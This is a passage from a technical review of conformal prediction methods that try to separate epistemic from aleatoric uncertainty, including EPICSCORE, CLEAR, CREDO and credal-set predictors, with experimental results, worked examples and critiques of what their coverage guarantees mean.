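*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* illustrates EPICSCORE on simulated data with one input variable. Inputs below 1.5 and above 8 make up 85 percent of the data, and their outcomes have little noise. The rest lie between 1.5 and 8, where outcomes are very noisy. They cluster around the middle of that range, and almost none are between 7 and 8. Two standard methods that adapt to noise gave wide intervals in the middle but narrow ones between 7 and 8, while EPICSCORE's intervals widened there. However, the noise between 7 and 8 is as high as in the rest of the noisy range, so a method with a perfect estimate of the noise would also give wide intervals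 there, even if it ignored epistemic uncertainty.

The paper also compares the methods on 13 regression datasets, with 50 random splits of each and a target coverage of 90 percent. Its main measure is the interval score, for which lower is better. The score adds the interval's width to a penalty for each miss, which at 90 percent target coverage is 20 times the distance from the true value to the interval.

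The best version of EPICSCORE, which used a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout, ranked first or statistically tied for first on 12 of the 13 datasets. With quantile models as the starting point, its score was 14 percent lower than CQR's and 15 percent lower than UACQR-S's on house prices, but about 1 percent higher than CQR's on data from a study of school classes. With absolute residuals, the largest gain was on health-care data, where the score was 32 percent lower than that of constant-width intervals.

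These gains cannot be attributed to epistemic uncertainty, because EPICSCORE's network also learns how noise varies between inputs, which lowers the interval score by itself. A baseline using the same network without dropout would have isolated the effect of the posterior, but there was none.

For classification, the researchers compared EPICSCORE with APS on CIFAR-100. They extracted image features with a pretrained network, trained a random forest on them and aimed for 80 percent coverage. The forest correctly classified 47 percent of test images. They then grouped the prediction sets by size and recorded the coverage of the worst-covered group. Averaged over ten runs, it was 73 percent for EPICSCORE and 55 percent for APS.

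They also picked out the 150 most unusual test images, those whose features were most isolated after compression to two dimensions. Both methods gave these images larger sets than they gave typical images, but the difference was bigger for EPICSCORE. APS never returned more than 20 labels. The unusual images came from the CIFAR-100 test set, so they had the same 100 classes and the same source as the calibration images. Isolated images may also be more ambiguous, and the experiment did not measure ambiguity.

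### Separate weights for noise and ignorance

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, keep the two uncertainties apart until the last step. Their interval runs from

f(x) − γ₁a₋(x) − γ₂e₋(x) to f(x) + γ₁a₊(x) + γ₂e₊(x),

where f(x) is the prediction, a is an estimated width due to noise and e an estimated width due to ignorance. The minus and plus signs allow different widths below and above the prediction. The procedure is as follows:

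1. Train an ensemble, in the main trials 100 models fitted to resampled copies of the training data, and use the median of their predictions as f(x). The distances from the median to the ensemble's outer percentiles give e.
2. Fit quantile models to the residuals. The distances from their median to their outer quantiles give a.
3. For each candidate ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁, find the smallest γ₁ at which the intervals cover the required share of held-out examples.
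4. Keep the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, which is equivalent to the interval score, on held-out examples.

The main experiments use the same held-out examples for steps 3 and 4, so the usual counting argument no longer guarantees coverage exactly. The researchers also ran a version with separate data for each step.

Their simulations come closest to directly testing whether interval width responds to epistemic uncertainty. In one, the noise was constant and the inputs were normally distributed, so data were scarce far from the centre. Intervals based on noise alone had good coverage in the centre but low coverage at the edges. Intervals based on the ensemble alone had slightly low coverage in the centre and were too wide at the edges. Coverage of the combined intervals stayed close to the 90 percent target throughout. Since the noise was constant, the additional width at the edges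 must reflect lack of data.

On 17 real datasets at 95 percent coverage, intervals from the ensemble alone were on average 17.5 percent wider than CLEAR's, and those from an improved form of CQR were 28.3 percent wider. Quantile models fitted to the residuals, with no epistemic term, gave intervals only 3 percent wider than CLEAR's, so most of the gain over CQR came from a better noise estimate. Removing the epistemic term had a larger effect on quantile loss, which rose by 9.4 percent.

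Azizi and colleagues' method also beat both versions of UACQR on 14 of the 17 datasets, but UACQR did better on insurance data. On an energy efficiency dataset, UACQR-P produced infinitely wide intervals in one of ten runs.

#### Whether the weights can be interpreted

CLEAR gives two numbers for each input, γ₁a(x) and γ₂e(x), and so appears to meet the single-input test. Azizi and colleagues say the balance between them is interpretable when both estimates are reliable up to a scaling factor. If one estimate fails, the weights shift to the other to compensate.

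Reliability may not be enough, because calibration uses only the total width. Suppose the estimated noise widths at two inputs are 2 and 4, and the estimated epistemic widths are 1 and 2. Noise and epistemic weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2) all give total widths of 2 and 4, so the data cannot distinguish them, although the epistemic share of the total is 0%, 50% and 100% respectively. The weights are informative only to the extent that the noise and epistemic widths vary differently between inputs.

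Azizi and colleagues tested the interpretation on house sales in Ames, Iowa. They removed features to increase aleatoric uncertainty and, separately, reduced the training data to increase epistemic uncertainty. The last column shows the ratio of the epistemic to the aleatoric part after calibration.

| Number of features | Share of training data | λ | Epistemic part / aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|
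| 2 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 80 | 100% | 14.45 | 7.72 |
| 80 | 50% | 17.97 | 14.09 |
| 80 | 20% | 100 | 250.5 |

The ratio changes in the expected direction each time. With two features, much of what determines a price counts as noise, and with less training data the epistemic share rises. This is a form of the data test, and few other conformal methods have been tested this way on real data.

The size of the last ratio is doubtful because the researchers searched for λ only between 0 and 100, and the value of 100 is the edge of that range. The aleatoric part also fell from roughly 11 percent of the interval's width to 0.4 percent, though discarding training examples does not make house prices less noisy. An aleatoric estimate should have stayed the same size in dollars while the epistemic part grew. The weights probably show which estimate tracked the errors better, not how much of each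 uncertainty was present.

### Envelopes around plausible models

*CREDO* also shows how an interval's width divides into parts. Its method has the same name and starts from a Bayesian model instead of a weighted sum:

1. Fit the Bayesian model on the training data and draw many plausible versions of it. Each version gives a central interval for the outcome at x, for example one that should contain it 90 percent of the time.
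2. Discard the most extreme lower bounds (a share γ/2 of the versions) and the most extreme upper bounds (another γ/2). The lowest and highest bounds that remain form the envelope.
3. Score each calibration example by its distance outside the envelope, with negative scores inside, and take the threshold τ.
4. Move both ends of every envelope outwards by τ.

The aleatoric part of the final width is the average width of the individual intervals from step 1. The epistemic part is the envelope's width beyond that average, and the remaining 2τ is calibration slack.

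Suppose that for two inputs, the plausible versions put the bounds at 8 and 12 on average, so the noise is the same. Each bound varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.1 at the familiar input and 1 at the input in the data gap. If the bounds are normally distributed, γ = 0.1 and τ = 0.15, the widths are as follows.

| | Familiar input | Input in the data gap |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 7.84 to 12.16 | 6.36 to 13.64 |
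| Aleatoric part | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Epistemic part | 0.33 | 3.29 |
| Calibration slack | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Final width | 4.63 | 7.59 |

This output separates the two uncertainties for a single input, as the model represents them. *CREDO* proves that, if the Bayesian model is correct, the envelope approaches the true bounds and τ goes to zero as data accumulate. The epistemic part then vanishes and the aleatoric part remains, as the data test requires.

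With an imperfect model, the slack term τ mixes noise and model error, as the ordinary threshold does. If every plausible version of the model underestimates the noise by the same amount, or if they all share a bias, τ rises by the same amount everywhere. A user who finds that half the width is slack therefore cannot attribute that half to either kind of uncertainty. If the envelopes are too wide, τ is negative and narrows every interval by the same amount.

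The epistemic part also depends on γ. In the gap, it is 3.29 with γ = 0.1 but would be 1.35 with γ = 0.5, although the posterior is the same. Like the summaries of a credal set, it can rank inputs, but its absolute size depends partly on the user's choice of γ.

#### Results on twelve datasets

*CREDO* tests the method on 12 regression datasets with 30 random splits each. To measure adaptation to sparse data, it marks about 5 percent of the test inputs as outliers and divides the average interval width on these by the average width on the most typical inputs. It also reports coverage on the outliers, against a target of 90 percent. The table gives results for the version with a fixed γ on six of the datasets.

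| Dataset | Width ratio: CQR | UACQR-S | EPICSCORE | CREDO | Outlier coverage: CQR | UACQR-S | EPICSCORE | CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 87% | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| Red wine | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 82% | 84% | 83% | 91% |
| School classes | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 79% | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| Electric grid | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 91% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
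| House prices | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 89% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Wave energy | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 85% | 85% | 84% | 86% |

CREDO's intervals widened most on the outliers in four of the six datasets, and its coverage there was usually closer to the target. The result was clearest on red wine, where CQR gave outliers narrower intervals than typical wines and covered only 82 percent of them.

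A high width ratio does not by itself show that a method detects epistemic uncertainty. On house prices, CQR's ratio is 1.36 even though CQR does not model epistemic uncertainty, probably because unusual houses have less predictable prices. The comparison is also confounded because CREDO used a Bayesian neural network, while all its rivals used decision trees, whose predictions become flat outside the range of the training data. Some of CREDO's advantage on outliers may come from this difference in models.

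On average over all inputs, CREDO was competitive but not always better. Its adaptive version had the best interval score, or tied for it, on nine datasets. On data from a power plant, its score was worse than that of CQR (17.65 against 15.30, where lower is better).

The adaptive version sets γ separately for each input, discarding fewer extreme bounds where the distance to a nearby training example is large. *CREDO* uses this version to test the division of width, and finds that outliers have a higher epistemic share than typical inputs, clearly in six of the 12 datasets. This result is partly due to the rule itself, which widens the epistemic part wherever training examples are far away. The width ratios are stronger evidence because they were almost the same with a fixed γ. In some datasets the epistemic share hardly differed between outliers and typical inputs, which the paper attributes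 to model constraints that make epistemic uncertainty uniform regardless of data density.

### Returning a set of label distributions

For classifiers, a more direct approach is to change what the method predicts. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, return a set of probability distributions over the labels. Their calibration examples carry a label distribution, such as the shares of annotators who chose each label, instead of a single label. The simplest version has four steps:

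1. Train a classifier on examples labelled with distributions.
2. For each calibration input, measure the distance between its label distribution and the classifier's prediction.
3. Take the usual threshold over these distances.
4. For a new input, return every distribution closer to the prediction than the threshold.

The returned credal set contains the new input's label distribution with probability at least 1 − α, by the usual counting argument. A set of labels cannot provide such a guarantee about the probabilities themselves.

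The method needs label distributions because single labels would add label noise to the scores. Suppose every input is a fair coin toss and the classifier correctly predicts one half. A single recorded outcome corresponds to the distribution (1, 0) or (0, 1), which is 0.5 away from the prediction in total variation distance. All the calibration scores are then 0.5, so the credal set must include every distribution from always heads to always tails, and a perfect classifier appears to have maximal epistemic uncertainty. With the true label distributions, every score is zero and the credal set contains only the correct prediction.

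Labels from real annotators only approximate the true label distribution. If ten people each judge a fair coin toss, the share who say heads differs from one half by chance, and even a perfect classifier needs a radius of 0.3 at 90 percent coverage. With 50 people it needs 0.12. The radius therefore depends partly on the number of annotators, which is unrelated to the classifier's epistemic uncertainty. Javanmardi and colleagues acknowledge that real label distributions are noisy versions of the true ones, and include experiments on synthetic data with such noise.

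They also tested the method on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which many annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other. The credal sets contained the distributions of the annotators' judgments at the guaranteed rate.

#### From a credal set to an epistemic value

The gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set measures epistemic uncertainty. By the same convention, the lowest entropy is the aleatoric part and the highest is the total. The table assumes two labels and a radius of 0.1.

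| Predicted probability of label 1 | Credal set | Lowest entropy (bits) | Highest entropy (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The calibrated radius is the same at every input, like the width of an absolute-residual interval, so the credal sets here are equally wide. The entropy gap is still about 25 times as large in the last row as in the first, because entropy is flat near a probability of one half and steep near certainty, not because epistemic uncertainty is higher. The diameter avoids this problem, but it is 0.2 for all three inputs, so it cannot identify an unfamiliar one.

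Javanmardi and colleagues also describe a version whose radius can vary. The model predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over label probabilities, and the credal set keeps every label distribution that is likely enough under it, with the cut-off set by calibration. If the cut-off is 5 percent of the peak likelihood, a Dirichlet with parameters 51 and 51 gives a credal set in which each label's probability ranges from 0.38 to 0.62. With parameters 2 and 2, the range is 0.01 to 0.99. How well the set's size reflects ignorance depends on the spread the network has learned to predict. The network learns this spread from how much label distributions vary among similar inputs. That variation includes the annotators' sampling error and gives the network little information about regions without data.

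#### Regions built from an average score

In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) use a classifier's predicted probabilities to score each label, with higher scores meaning a better fit. They score a distribution over labels by averaging the label scores, weighted by the distribution's probabilities. Calibration on label distributions sets a minimum score, and the method keeps every distribution that reaches it. They prove that the kept distributions form a credal set, which contains the label distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

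They derive the smallest set of labels that has probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution in this region. These label sets are never larger than those of an earlier method by Stutz and co-authors, and sometimes smaller. The true label lies in the set with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), or 81 percent if both error rates are 10 percent.

Caprio and colleagues claim that the regions can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty because they contain the true distribution with high probability. But this does not make a region's size a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a label's score is its predicted probability and the classifier predicts one half for each of two labels. Every distribution over those labels then has an average score of 0.5, so the region contains either all distributions or none, even when the classifier has learned the probabilities of a fair coin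 perfectly.

The entropy gap also gives an odd result on these regions, because all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. A weighted average is highest when all the weight falls on the best-scoring label, so every non-empty region includes the distribution that makes this label certain. That distribution has zero entropy. The usual convention takes the lowest entropy in the region as the aleatoric part, which is therefore zero for every input. The same is true of the credal set built from p-values.

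Like LAC and APS, these regions and the fixed-radius credal sets depend on a new input only through one vector of predicted probabilities, so they cannot distinguish the fair coin from the unknown Swahili word. Repeated labels remove noise from the calibration scores, but they do not identify the new inputs for which the classifier's epistemic uncertainty is high.

### Credal sets as the input

Bernoulli prediction sets, the method of Javanmardi and colleagues that includes each label with some probability, work in the other direction. They take a credal set, typically from an ensemble, and turn it into labels. If b₁ to b_K are the inclusion probabilities of the K labels, the method minimises their sum subject to

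b₁π₁ + … + b_Kπ_K ≥ 1 − α

for the label probabilities π of every ensemble member. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. When the ensemble agrees perfectly there is one constraint, and the method reduces to the randomised form of APS. If one credal set lies inside another, its prediction set is at most as large, so size cannot rise as the credal set shrinks. It can stay the same, as it did for the two coins.

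If the credal set contains the true label probabilities, the prediction set has at least 90 percent coverage at that input. The researchers confirmed this on 1,000 synthetic cases. In practice the credal set may not contain the true probabilities, so they tested two ways of handling that.

The first approach used credal sets of fixed radius, calibrated on CIFAR-10 photographs with human label distributions as in the 2024 method. The table shows the results for progressively lower required shares of credal sets that contain the annotators' distribution.

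| Credal sets containing the annotators' distribution | Images with at least 90% coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 6.55 |
| 80% | 93% | 1.72 |
| 70% | 84% | 1.18 |

An average of 6.55 labels out of ten is very large for photographs that a classifier recognises easily. The sets are this large because all images share the same radius. Suppose the classifier is certain of its top label and the radius is r. The credal set then allows any other label a probability of r, so to reach 90 percent coverage the method must include each of the nine others with probability 1 − 0.1/r. At r = 0.1 the set has one label, and at r = 0.2 it has 5.5 on average. A minority of images with large disagreement sets the radius, so even clear images receive about half the labels, and their set size reflects the calibration set rather than the photograph.

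The second test used credal sets from an ensemble of neural networks, without assuming that the sets contained the true label distribution. The researchers raised the required coverage level until 90 percent of calibration inputs had at least 90 percent coverage under their label distributions. They also tried the same correction with single labels instead of distributions.

| Dataset | Measure | No calibration | Label distributions | Single labels |
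|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Inputs with at least 90% coverage | 52% | 90% | 52% |
| | Average set size | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| ChaosNLI (3 labels) | Inputs with at least 90% coverage | 61% | 91% | 90% |
| | Average set size | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| QualityMRI (2 labels) | Inputs with at least 90% coverage | 33% | 94% | 77% |
| | Average set size | 1.36 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A credal set that contains the true distribution always gives enough coverage, so wherever coverage fell short, the ensemble's credal set did not contain the annotators' distribution. This happened for at least 48 percent of the CIFAR-10 images and 67 percent of the medical images in QualityMRI. Some of these images fell only slightly short. For example, if every network gives the same label probability 1, the method includes that label with probability 0.9. If one of 50 annotators chose a different label, coverage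 is 88.2 percent and the image counts as a failure.

Single labels fail on CIFAR-10 because calibrating with them requires only that the method include the recorded label with probability at least 0.9. A classifier that is right on more than 90 percent of images already meets this requirement, so calibration does not change the sets.

Calibration with label distributions restored coverage on all three datasets, but it raised the required level equally for every input, so it does not show which of the ensemble's credal sets were too narrow.

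### What the guarantee covers

| Method | Source of epistemic information | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| UACQR | disagreement in an ensemble of quantile models | the outcome, averaged over inputs |
| EPICSCORE | posterior over the distribution of scores | the outcome, averaged over inputs |
| CLEAR | spread of an ensemble's predictions | the outcome, averaged over inputs (with separate data for the weights) |
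| CREDO | posterior over the predicted bounds | the outcome, averaged over inputs |
| Credal set predictors and regions | distance or fit between predictions and repeated labels | the label distribution, averaged over inputs |
| Calibrated Bernoulli sets | ensemble, corrected with repeated labels | at least 90% coverage at a chosen share of inputs |

None of these guarantees means that the epistemic estimate is accurate. Calibration would still give 90 percent coverage on average if CREDO's epistemic widths were assigned to inputs at random, without looking at the outcomes, because the counting argument holds for any score. In the trials of EPICSCORE and CREDO, which aimed for 90 percent coverage, all the methods came close on average, including CQR, which has no epistemic estimate.

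Average coverage barely measures how a method performs in a data gap. In the simulated example for EPICSCORE, about one input in 9,000 falls between 7 and 8, so a method that missed every outcome there would lose only about 0.01 percentage points of average coverage. Coverage on outliers is a better check, but it needs outcomes for unusual inputs, and it can be high because a method allowed for noise.

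The effect of a poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty depends on the kind of error. If an ensemble overestimates it by the same factor everywhere, UACQR-S and CLEAR correct the error, since calibration rescales the epistemic width. If the ensemble's spread is unrelated to its errors, CLEAR can reduce the weight on the spread to zero and use only the noise estimate, provided there are enough held-out examples to detect the problem. The CLEAR paper used at least 150 in every dataset and warns that the weights could overfit with fewer.

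If all the members make the same wrong prediction in a data gap, no method that relies on their disagreement can widen the interval there. In the CREDO example, if the bounds varied by only 0.1 in the gap, the interval would be 4.63 wide, the same as for the familiar input, and its epistemic part would be 0.33, however wrong the bounds were. Calibration would not detect the error, because almost no calibration examples fall in the gap.
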